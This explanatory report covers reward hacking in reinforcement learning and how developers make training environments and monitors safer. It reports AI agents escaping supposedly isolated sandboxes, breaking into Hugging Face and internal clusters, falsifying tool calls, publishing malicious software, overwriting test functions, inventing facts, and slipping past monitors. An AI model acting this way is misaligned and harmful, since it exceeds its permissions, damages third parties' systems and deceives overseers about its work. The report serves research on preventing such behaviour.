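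Designers could make the safe version look more like the full one, but each feature they add might introduce a hack. Random data avoid the difference in appearance because they come from the full environment, but the agent must still generalise from clumsy to skilled behaviour.

### Training environments for language-model agents

A language-model agent completes tasks by writing and running code, reading files and using other programs. Random commands almost never fix a bug, so random behaviour is no use as seed data for these agents, and developers need safe environments instead. A typical safe environment is a *container*, an isolated software environment that holds a project with a bug in it. The agent edits the project, and a set of tests determines the reward.

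Many of these tasks come from real projects whose programmers have since fixed the bug. The fix may still be in the project's Git history, which records past changes to its files, so an agent could copy it and pass the tests without solving the task itself. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), IQuest Research's technical report on an open-weight model for command-line work, describes how the developers prevent this. In software-engineering tasks, they keep the history only up to the version from which the agent starts. In tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, they delete the history unless the task needs it. They also remove files that could reveal a solution, and isolate each environment from hidden evaluation data and other tasks' resources.

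Another benchmark, ProgramBench, uses a fresh container that holds only a compiled program and the task's documentation. This seems safer than cleaning up an existing project, because designers have only a few items to check instead of having to recognise everything in the project that might help an agent cheat. But agents in ordinary use work on projects with long histories and often have internet access. Values learned in a bare container may not carry over to such projects, just as they carried over badly when the walls were removed in Absent Supervisor.

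In addition to preparation, IQuest-Q1 blocks forbidden actions while the agent works and audits the finished trajectories. The blocking rules come from hacks the developers have already seen, so a new kind of hack may get past them. Their account of these measures doesn't report how many hacks each one stops.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some idea of how often training environments are faulty. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, but doesn't say how many of the flagged environments could be hacked.

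Anthropic found that some faulty environments had stayed in training because its automated monitors missed them or human reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings about them. Even a low rate of missed faults matters to designers who want clean seed data. If 1 per cent of environments remain hackable after review, a random selection of 100 has only a 37 per cent chance of containing no hackable ones. When a selection does contain any, the data stay clean only if the agent doesn't find the hacks.

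The company also trained a model on 80 real environments that models had hacked during training or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulated tests, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to other organisations. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the same model before this training and on several released models, and none misbehaved as much. This suggests that contaminated data can teach a broader willingness to cheat as well as particular hacks. A model trained on such data would be a poor choice for generating new seed data.

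### Tests that reject correct work and tests that can be gamed

A safe environment for a coding agent also needs sound tests, and a test can be unsound in two ways. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts lists. If a test requires an exact error message that is not in the instructions, it will reject functions that sort correctly, and honest work will get too little observed reward. If a test checks only three fixed lists, an agent can pass it with a function that stores those three answers, and this hack will get too much observed reward.

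*IQuest-Q1* describes a basic check for each fault. A reference solution has to pass the tests, and a submission that does nothing has to fail them. The first check shows that the tests accept one correct solution, but they might still reject others. The second shows that an agent can't pass by doing nothing, but the function with three stored answers would still pass. The process therefore also uses AI agents as judges to look for leaked solutions, weak tests and inconsistencies between the instructions and the tests, so the judges' findings have to be trusted too.

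A test that rejects every honest solution doesn't reward a hack directly, but it leaves cheating as the only way to earn reward, and training then reinforces whatever cheating succeeds. It would also spoil seed data, because the reward model would learn to give honest work no reward. Anthropic found that environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour if they are vulnerable to cheating or can't be solved without it. It advises its evaluation partners to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do so and may go beyond the task's intended limits.

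### Supposedly isolated agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in supposedly isolated environments had reached real computer systems. This happened during evaluations of the agents' ability to break into computers, not during training, but developers rely on similar isolation to keep training environments safe.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that it assumed would keep them off the internet and out of contact with one another. It had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but the agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a service they could reach from inside it. They communicated with one another, got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They later gained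 administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The clearest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information, and they didn't verify the company's own report.

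Testing a sandbox covers only the attacks the testers try. In Ant and HalfCheetah, the seed data stayed clean because the agent lacked the skill to reach the hack, but here the agents had skills the testers hadn't allowed for. An environment that is safe for one agent may be unsafe for a more capable one, so developers would have to test it again for each new model.

Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part in the incident. Before it, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. These were 22 per cent of all the tasks, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. A task that no model has solved may still be solvable, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

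OpenAI describes attempts to find solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents had already obtained a correct answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got it. According to OpenAI, its scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores. A filter like MCVL, which checks only transitions with surprising rewards, might have caught the earlier cheating but would not have checked the attack itself.

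Some of this behaviour had already appeared in training runs, where agents left their first message on 12 May and gained internet access on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant the activity was. OpenAI later found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. Data from these supposedly isolated environments would therefore have been unsafe to use as seed data without further checks.

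Records of what agents did may also need checking. Wijk and colleagues estimated that agents had falsified tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, although all the observed cases were small in scale.

OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation fell sharply when it ran them with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product. The largest reduction was by a factor of more than 100. A developer who had collected data only with that setup could have concluded that the model was safe, and then seen it behave very differently in the evaluation without that setup.

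Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the environments, so the models didn't have to break out of anything. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six, affecting three organisations, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In one of those runs, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

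Anthropic revised this account in a later assessment. The first review had missed some transcripts from environments with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from training environments. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The reliability of the search depends partly on how well Claude judges other Claude models.

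Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models had written about their beliefs. In further tests, it reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, though it still believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

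Both companies have since tightened their environments. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators of models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also wants models to be told in the prompt not to use the internet, instead of being told that they have no access. In August, OpenAI was still holding many training and evaluation runs of its Astra models until it could move them to environments that met its stricter security requirements.

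## Starting with simpler tasks and simpler rewards

Developers who can't rule out hacks in a full environment may still be able to rule them out in a small one. Opryshko and colleagues list training on simpler tasks as another possible source of seed data, though they didn't test it. A coding agent might learn to fix one-line bugs, where a person can check every fix, before it works on whole projects.

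A related proposal keeps the task the same but simplifies the reward. The agent first trains on a simple reward, such as 1 point for finishing a race and 0 otherwise, and the designers later add terms for speed or fuel. The easier task serves as a trusted environment and the simpler reward as a trusted reward, but only early in training.

### What a simple start saves and costs

In a simple task the agent can reach fewer states, so designers can check a larger share of them. They can go through the corridor in Box Moving cell by cell, but a task with 20 independent yes-or-no features has about a million states. A reward with fewer terms also gives the agent fewer ways to give up some of one term for more of another, and a reward with a single term gives it no way to do so. That term can still be measured wrongly, as when Qwen3-4B overwrote the function that tested its programs.

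The main drawback is slower learning. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out that a reward that exactly matches the goal is often *sparse*, for example 1 on success and 0 otherwise, so experts tend to replace it with a denser one they find by trial and error. Suppose that success takes ten correct moves in a row, with four choices each time. An agent acting at random will succeed about once in a million attempts and learn nothing from the others. A bonus for each correct move would teach it something in one attempt out of four.

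A simple reward slows learning less if the agent can already do part of the task. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) compares four rewards for a language-model agent that learns to gain administrator rights on Linux machines. After learning from examples, the agent succeeded in 76 per cent of runs, so even a plain reward for success gave it plenty to learn from. With that reward it reached 88 per cent at its best, compared with 87 to 90 per cent with the three more elaborate rewards.

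One of the added terms, a bonus based on rounds (the agent's turns), did harm. After 1,000 training steps, agents with the bonus succeeded 8 percentage points less often than agents without it, whether the experimenters added it to the plain reward (75 per cent against 83) or to a reward that also took account of cost (79 against 87). The bonus encouraged agents to try familiar exploits before they had seen any evidence that these would work. With 100 test runs per figure, either gap alone could be due to chance, but two gaps of the same size make chance a less likely explanation.

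### CoastRunners

The boat race that Everitt and colleagues retell comes from the video game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes it first-hand. The game awards points only for hitting targets laid out beside the route, not for progress along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, timing its loops to knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

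An error like this can get into an agent's values before any hacking occurs. Suppose designers protect the boat with MCVL, the filter that screens new experience, and collect their seed data from ordinary racing. The data contain no hacks, because the boat hits targets only on its way round the course. But the reward model learns that targets are worth points wherever they are. When the boat later reaches the lagoon, the points it earns match the model's prediction, so the filter runs no check.

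A check wouldn't help either. If an ordinary race earns 100 points and circling in the lagoon earns 120 in the same time, the forecast policy that circles gets the higher score, so the filter accepts the transition.

A simpler first reward could have prevented this. If the boat had first learned from a reward for finishing the race, its reward model would predict no reward for hitting a target. Hitting the first target in the lagoon would then trigger a check, and a forecast policy that circled without finishing would score badly. Hitting targets on the course would still pass the check, since the boat could do so and still finish. However, the boat would receive no reward until it had completed a whole race.

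OpenAI also suggested training agents on many similar games so that they could infer a "common sense" reward, for example that racing games are usually about finishing. In the same post, OpenAI warned that this inference can go wrong, because an agent that has played games with a small penalty for driving off the road may conclude that doing so doesn't matter much in a new setting where the stakes are higher.

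### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers often want to keep a plain reward and still guide the agent. Adding rewards for steps towards the goal is called *reward shaping*. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to add such rewards without changing the best policy. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses the example of a bicycle that must pass through four positions in a row to reach a goal. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and the last move, to the goal, earns 100. Suppose the designers add 3 points for each forward move between positions but no penalty for moving back. One move forward and one back now earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle can collect points forever without reaching the goal. Randløv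 and Alstrøm reported a real case in 1998. They rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

The solution is to give every state a number, its *potential* $\Phi(s)$, and to reward only changes in potential:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a trajectory of $T$ steps, the added rewards telescope:

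$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. Without discounting, a trajectory that ends where it began adds zero. With discounting and bounded potentials, the last term shrinks towards zero over time, so an endless trajectory adds $-\Phi(s_0)$ in total whatever the agent does.

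In the bicycle example, which has no discounting, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9.

| Bicycle's route | Original reward | With +3 for each forward move between positions | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

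Both kinds of shaping encourage the bicycle to move forward, but only the potential takes the points back when it returns.

Shaping of this kind lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change, and nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. The ideal potential is each state's value under the best policy. Designers who knew those values would have little need to train the agent, but a rough estimate is enough. For a gridworld in which moves succeed 80 per cent of the time, Klassen gives the example of minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A poor estimate can slow learning, but it can't make a different policy optimal.

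The guarantee covers only the added terms. In OpenAI's account of CoastRunners, the game score was the whole reward, so adding a potential for progress along the course would leave circling as the best policy. Designers would have to replace the score with a reward for finishing and turn the targets into a potential, such as the number of different targets the boat has hit so far. Hitting the same target again would then add nothing, but designers would still have to trust the reward for finishing.

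### Simpler rewards that reverse a ranking

Replacing a detailed reward with a simpler one is riskier than adding a potential. Skalse and colleagues call one reward function a *simplification* of another if it treats as equal some policies that the original ranks differently, but never reverses a ranking or breaks a tie. Many natural ways of simplifying a reward don't meet this definition.

One of their examples replaces a smooth, bell-shaped reward with a step, much like replacing a mark with pass or fail. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent can stand at A, B or C, where the intended rewards are 0.1, 0.4 and 1, and the step reward is 0 at A and 1 at B and C. An agent that goes to A or C with equal chance earns an average of 0.5 on the step reward and 0.55 on the intended one. If it learns to stay at B instead, its step reward rises to 1 and its intended reward falls to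 0.4. The step reward therefore favours a certain, mediocre result over a gamble with a higher average intended reward.

The reversal depends on the agent's ability to act at random. If the agent can use any stochastic policy, the theorem rules out every non-trivial simplification. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because it leaves the whole ranking of policies unchanged.

If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, some simplifications are possible, but designers can't freely choose which differences between policies to ignore. In one of the paper's environments, an agent decides at each step which of two rooms to be in next. It has four deterministic policies: always go to the first room, stay put, always go to the second room, or keep switching. Suppose the intended reward ranks them in that order, from worst to best. A reward function can treat the two worst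 policies as equal and keep the rest in order. But any reward function that treats the middle two as equal, without reversing any part of the ranking, makes all four equal.

Skalse and colleagues use their cleaning robot example to offer a rule of thumb for omissions. A reward can safely leave things out if, together, they matter less than any single thing it includes. Designers need a fairly good idea of the intended reward to apply this rule. The researchers also conclude, with some caution, that a reward for a narrow task will nearly always be hackable if the intended reward covers everything people value. They therefore recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting and validating the policy before deployment.

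### Treating the first reward as evidence

A reward that works in a simple environment may be wrong about things that environment doesn't contain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that the agent should treat the written reward only as evidence of what the designers want. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind.

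In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let $w^*$ be the intended weights, $\tilde w$ the weights the designer wrote down and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature totals of a robot that optimises $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$. The designer then chooses $\tilde w$ with probability

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big),$$

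where a higher $\beta$ stands for a more competent designer. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief about the intended weights is

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior, and $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written.

Suppose the designer can write one of two rewards. The first sends the robot around a lawn in 10 steps, and the second sends it across in 6 steps, 4 of them on grass. She writes the first. If the true reward is −1 per step and a further −2 for each step on grass, the routes are worth −10 and −14, and with $\beta = 1$ she would write the first reward about 98 per cent of the time. If grass is harmless, the routes are worth −10 and −6, and she would write it about 2 per cent of the time. The robot can therefore be fairly sure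 that she wants it to keep off the grass. But neither route contains lava, so even a large penalty for lava would not have changed her choice, and the robot's belief about lava remains the same as its prior.

A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava can plan for the worst case by sampling plausible reward weights and picking the route that does best under the least favourable ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps also had 5 per cent lava, which the designer had never considered. A robot that optimised the written reward literally was liable to drive through the lava, while the robot with inverse reward design avoided it.

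A second version modelled reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but in the test some cells looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The written reward relied on one sensor, so the robot that followed it literally could go to the false targets. The other robot accounted for the fact that a reward based on the second sensor would have worked equally well in training, and it went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

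The experimenters then removed the lava indicator and gave the robot 50 raw measurements per cell. The method still worked well when they fitted the written reward directly to the measurements. It did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target and the written reward scored the labels. That reward was no longer a weighted sum of the measurements, so the robot had to both find a weighted sum that led to similar behaviour and estimate its own uncertainty.

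A cautious robot avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it could ask the designer about such cases. Their method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the intended reward. Most importantly, it assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the training environment. In CoastRunners, the agent trained on a course with the lagoon, so inverse reward design would have treated circling there as evidence of what the designers wanted. It would have helped only if they had designed the score for a course without a lagoon.

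### From easy tasks to hard ones

Even a correct reward on an easy task can teach an agent the wrong goal. If every training course ends at the right-hand edge of the map, a boat rewarded for finishing may learn to head right, and keep doing so on a course that ends elsewhere. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent's skills carry over to the new setting, but it uses them to pursue something that merely coincided with the intended goal during training.

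Good behaviour may also disappear once a later reward favours a hack. In Opryshko and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary learners started from the same pretrained networks and seed data as MCVL but still learned to hack. Besides early training, the agent needed protection from the later rewards. The filter provided this protection in all seven tasks, and a frozen reward model provided it in five.

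*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. The experimenters gave gpt-oss-20b three stages of character training, which teaches a model to follow stated values or rules, and then trained it on programming tasks with loopholes. They evaluated it on tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. The character training didn't prevent reward hacking.

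Easier tasks make hacking less likely during training, because an agent that can solve a problem honestly has less to gain from a loophole. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B ten times on each of several sets of programming problems. Without monitoring, the model learned to hack in 60 per cent of runs on the easiest set and in all runs on the hardest. Extending the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

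A clean record on easy tasks is also weak evidence of how a model will behave on hard ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five language models on games with built-in hacks and found that, for most models and games, hacking became more frequent as the task got harder. When the models kept a memory from one game to the next, hacking tended to recur once it had started.

Hacks learned on simple tasks can spread to harder ones. Wong and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Carson Denison and others, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, as evidence that models progress from simple hacks to complex ones. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file tests it. It can edit both files, so it can also pass by changing the puzzle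 or the test. The experimenters checked the arithmetic separately to distinguish real solutions from hacks.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The experimenters then took models that hadn't and, before reinforcement learning, trained them on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini. About 1.2 per cent of these solutions, fewer than 200, were hacks. The models still hacked almost never at the start of reinforcement learning, so a test at that point would have found little wrong. But by the end, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96 per cent of the time. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout. Llama3.2-3B stayed below 20 per cent with the original data, but reached about 80 per cent in a separate test that trained it on 2,000 solutions, at least 5 per cent of which were hacks.

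The hacking also carried over to HumanEval and LeetCode, two sets of ordinary programming problems, where it consisted of copying answers from the visible tests or returning fixed values that would pass them.

The hacks got into the first stage because the experimenters had kept every solution that passed the tests, which is common practice. On a puzzle this simple, they could have kept only solutions with correct arithmetic. Designers who start with an easy task because they can check its reward should also use that check to select the training data.

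## Monitoring trajectories and discarding suspected hacks

Most tasks don't have an exact check like the arithmetic in *Countdown-Code*. Developers can still train in an environment that may contain hacks if they have a *monitor*, which is a person, program or model that reads trajectories and flags suspected hacks. They then have to trust the monitor instead of assuming that the environment is safe.

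A monitor can work with less information than a correct reward would need. In Box Moving, it would only have to detect that the box was sinking while the score climbed, whereas a correct reward would have to measure how well the run moved the box.

### Kinds of monitor

The simplest monitors follow fixed rules. A program can search an agent's commands for attempts to open a hidden test file or download an existing fix. Rules take little compute to run and are easy to inspect, but they catch only hacks that someone has thought to describe.

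*Held-out tests* are tests that the agent can't see or change. In the sorting task, the function with three stored answers would pass on the three visible lists and fail on a held-out fourth. Held-out tests are most useful as a monitor when they cover only some of the tasks, because if they covered all of them, they could serve as the reward.

Anomaly detection doesn't require a description of the hack. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) proposes a task called Polynomaly, in which a detector gets a trusted policy of moderate quality and has to decide whether another policy is behaving abnormally. The detector judges whole policies, so a flag would be a reason to stop training rather than to discard a single trajectory. A policy might also look abnormal because it is better than the trusted one, a problem shared by distance penalties.

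They proposed the task because hacks can appear with little warning. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability, for instance by changing the size of their networks. The intended reward fell in five cases, and in four of those it fell sharply at some threshold. In the traffic simulator, only the larger networks learned to block the on-ramp. Someone who built a monitor from the small networks' behaviour would have had no examples of this hack.

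A language-model judge reads the task and the agent's response and returns a verdict or a score. Developers can describe hacking to the judge in general terms, so it may catch hacks that no rule covers. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it writes, to estimate whether the response is a hack. Probes take little compute to run, but they need labelled examples for training.

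### What can follow a flag

*IQuest-Q1* uses rules and language-model judges to check each trajectory's commands, tool outputs and submitted solution for behaviour such as copying a leaked fix, reading hidden tests or editing the evaluation script. It excludes confirmed hacks from training and can send suspicious cases for further review. It also uses the hacks it finds to tighten the environment's restrictions. When a rule blocks a forbidden action during a run, the agent gets a message about it and can continue without the forbidden resource.

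In reinforcement learning, they also penalise hacks. A model diagnoses what went wrong in a trajectory, but its diagnosis affects the reward only if the execution records support it. The agent learns from its own mistakes but not from faults in the environment. Training discards the trajectory if the evaluator is faulty.

The agent learns nothing from a discarded trajectory, so it stays about as likely to hack as before. Penalising hacks makes them less likely, but each false alarm also penalises honest work. In MCVL, penalties also made later hacks harder to forecast, but this drawback doesn't apply to a monitor that reads trajectories directly.

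### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 trajectories, of which 5 per cent are hacks. The monitor flags 90 per cent of the hacks (its *recall*) and 2 per cent of the honest trajectories.

| Trajectories | Hacks | Honest | Share that are hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Flagged and discarded | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| Left for training | 50 | 9,310 | 0.53% |

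If $h$ is the share of hacks before filtering and $h'$ the share afterwards, then

$$\frac{h'}{1-h'} = \frac{1-\text{recall}}{1-\text{false-alarm rate}}\cdot\frac{h}{1-h}.$$

Filtering with this monitor multiplies the odds that a trajectory is a hack by 0.1/0.98, or about 0.10, whatever the starting odds. If half of all trajectories are hacks, 9.3 per cent of those that pass the filter will be hacks. If 90 per cent are hacks, 48 per cent of those that pass will be. A filter that is good enough early in training may therefore fail later if hacks become more common, even if the monitor gets no worse.

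Half a per cent may already be too much, given that about 1.2 per cent was enough to set off widespread hacking in *Countdown-Code*.

Real monitors often leave more hacks behind than the one in this example. Wong and colleagues measured several monitors on labelled solutions to programming problems with the `run_tests()` loophole. The last column of the table repeats the calculation, assuming that 5 per cent of trajectories are hacks.

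| Monitor | Recall | False alarms | Hacks among the trajectories left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on general examples of deception | 51% | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-235B as judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| GLM 5.1 as judge | 67% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 as judge | 87% | 4.7% | 0.7% |

### How training can enlarge the remainder

The missed hacks influence training more than these shares suggest, because training reinforces whatever earns the most reward. If 20 per cent of honest attempts succeed, 1,862 of the 9,310 honest trajectories in the first example earn full reward, as do the 50 missed hacks. Hacks then make up 0.53 per cent of the filtered trajectories but 2.6 per cent of the successful ones, and they account for every success on problems that the agent can't solve honestly.

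Many language-model developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to the same problem and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. Suppose 15 of the 16 answers in a group are wrong and earn 0.5 each for correct formatting, while the other is a hack that the monitor missed and earns 3.5. The average is about 0.69, so the hack is 2.81 above it and each wrong answer is only 0.19 below. The update therefore strongly favours the hack, and the next batch will probably contain more hacks. A monitor that still misses a tenth of them will then miss a larger number.

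A penalty can fail in the same way if it is too small. *Steering RL Training* works through a case in which a correct answer earns 3 points, correct formatting earns 0.5, and the penalty for a flagged hack is 3. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of hacks, a hack earns on average

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8.$$

Training still favours hacking over an honest wrong answer, which earns 0.5. A penalty of 4 would lower the average reward for a hack to −0.1.

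Whether hacking also beats an honest *attempt* depends on how often such attempts succeed. Let $s$ be that success rate, $P$ the penalty, and $a$ the monitor's accuracy, which for simplicity is the same for hacks and honest answers. A hack earns $3.5 - aP$ on average, and an honest attempt earns $0.5 + 3s - (1-a)P$. Hacking pays better if

$$3(1-s) > (2a-1)P.$$

With a penalty of 3, this reduces to $s < 2(1-a)$. With a 90 per cent accurate monitor, an honest attempt has the higher expected reward once the model solves more than 20 per cent of the problems. With a 70 per cent accurate monitor, the threshold is 60 per cent. With a penalty of 4 and 90 per cent accuracy, an honest attempt always has the higher expected reward, though false alarms then take more reward away from honest answers. The calculation does not cover whether the model will discover the hack.

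### Comparing monitors with a loophole-free baseline

The experiments with Qwen3-4B in *Steering RL Training* (December 2025) used 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The prompt named `run_tests()` as the evaluation function but didn't mention that the model could replace it. An answer counted as a hack if it passed the model's own version of the function but failed the real tests. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of its answers.

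The experimenters trained a baseline without the loophole and trained each version with the loophole three times for 200 steps. They tried each monitor both with a 3-point penalty and with *screening*, which removes flagged answers from the update. One monitor used the real tests, so it was always right. Another was a probe trained on hacked and honest solutions, and a third was the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge.

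| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| No loophole (baseline) | About 0% hacks |
| Loophole, no monitor | 79% hacks |
| Perfect monitor, penalty | About 0% hacks |
| Perfect monitor, screening | 0.9% hacks |
| Probe, penalty | 0% hacks |
| Probe, screening | One of three runs learned to hack |
| Judge, penalty | No run above 20% hacks |
| Judge, screening | Two of three runs learned to hack |

Without a monitor, the model replaced the test function in another 14 per cent of its answers, although its solutions to those problems were correct.

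With a perfect monitor, the model solved more problems than the baseline with either penalties or screening. The experimenters hadn't expected this and don't have a firm explanation. Less accurate monitors led to weaker coding. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3).

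Penalties prevented hacks better than screening did. Four screening runs, but only one penalty run, ended with hacks in more than 20 per cent of answers. False alarms can explain this difference. The judge caught roughly 85 to 95 per cent of the hacks during training, but only about half of its verdicts were correct, so most of its errors were false alarms. Penalising the answers it flagged still discouraged hacking, whereas screening them out removed honest answers and gave the missed hacks a larger share of each update. In one run that screened with the probe, more than half of the answers were discarded, and hacks came to make up most of the rest.

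The experimenters also simulated less accurate monitors by randomly flipping some of the perfect monitor's verdicts. With 90 per cent accuracy and a penalty, the model learned to hack in one of three runs, and the hacking rate averaged 15 per cent across the three. The probe did better despite being only 80 per cent accurate, perhaps because it responded to something that comes before a hack. But with three runs each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

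They also tested *inoculation prompting*, which doesn't need a monitor. Developers add a prompt that encourages the model to hack during training, then remove it afterwards, hoping the model will learn to hack only when asked. Results varied widely between runs, and the prompt that gave the best protection also reduced coding performance the most.

### More runs and two more environments

Wong and colleagues later ran each version ten times, for 400 steps. Even screening with a perfect monitor failed in four of the ten runs. The monitor removed every hack, but the definition of a hack excluded answers that replaced the test function and also solved the problem. Those answers stayed in the training data with full reward, so the model kept learning to replace the function, a habit that leads to hacks.

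The probe results also differed between the two studies. In the earlier study, the probe was trained on data from models that already used this kind of hack. The main probe in the later study was trained on general examples of deception, and most runs that used it as a penalty learned to hack. Wong and colleagues then trained a probe on solutions from three unmonitored runs that had learned the hack. This probe suppressed hacking in repeats of those three runs and in seven new runs. Probes therefore worked best when the experimenters already had plenty of examples of the hack they wanted to prevent.

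Two other environments have no test function to overwrite. In one, a model answers medical questions and gets half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In the other, it writes short biographies, and the number of facts counts double in its reward. This double weight taught the model to invent facts. Its score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of claims that a checker could support fell from 23 to 11 per cent.

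The first monitors they tried had little effect in either environment, although the medical judge helped somewhat. They then lowered the threshold for flagging a trajectory, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a stronger judge. The improved judge cut hacking by 23 percentage points in the medical task, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole, and by 86 points in the biographies. The improved probe did about as well as the judge in the medical task, but cut hacking in the biographies by only 9 points. It caught 68 per cent of hacks in the validation data but only about 30 per cent of those that appeared during training.

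### What undetected hacks can cost

A missed hack could harm more than the skill being trained. Wong and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and others, 2025) as evidence that models that learn to hack can become *emergently misaligned*, meaning that a narrow kind of bad behaviour in training leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations. The model that Anthropic trained on 80 hackable environments fits this pattern, since it went on to attack simulated systems.

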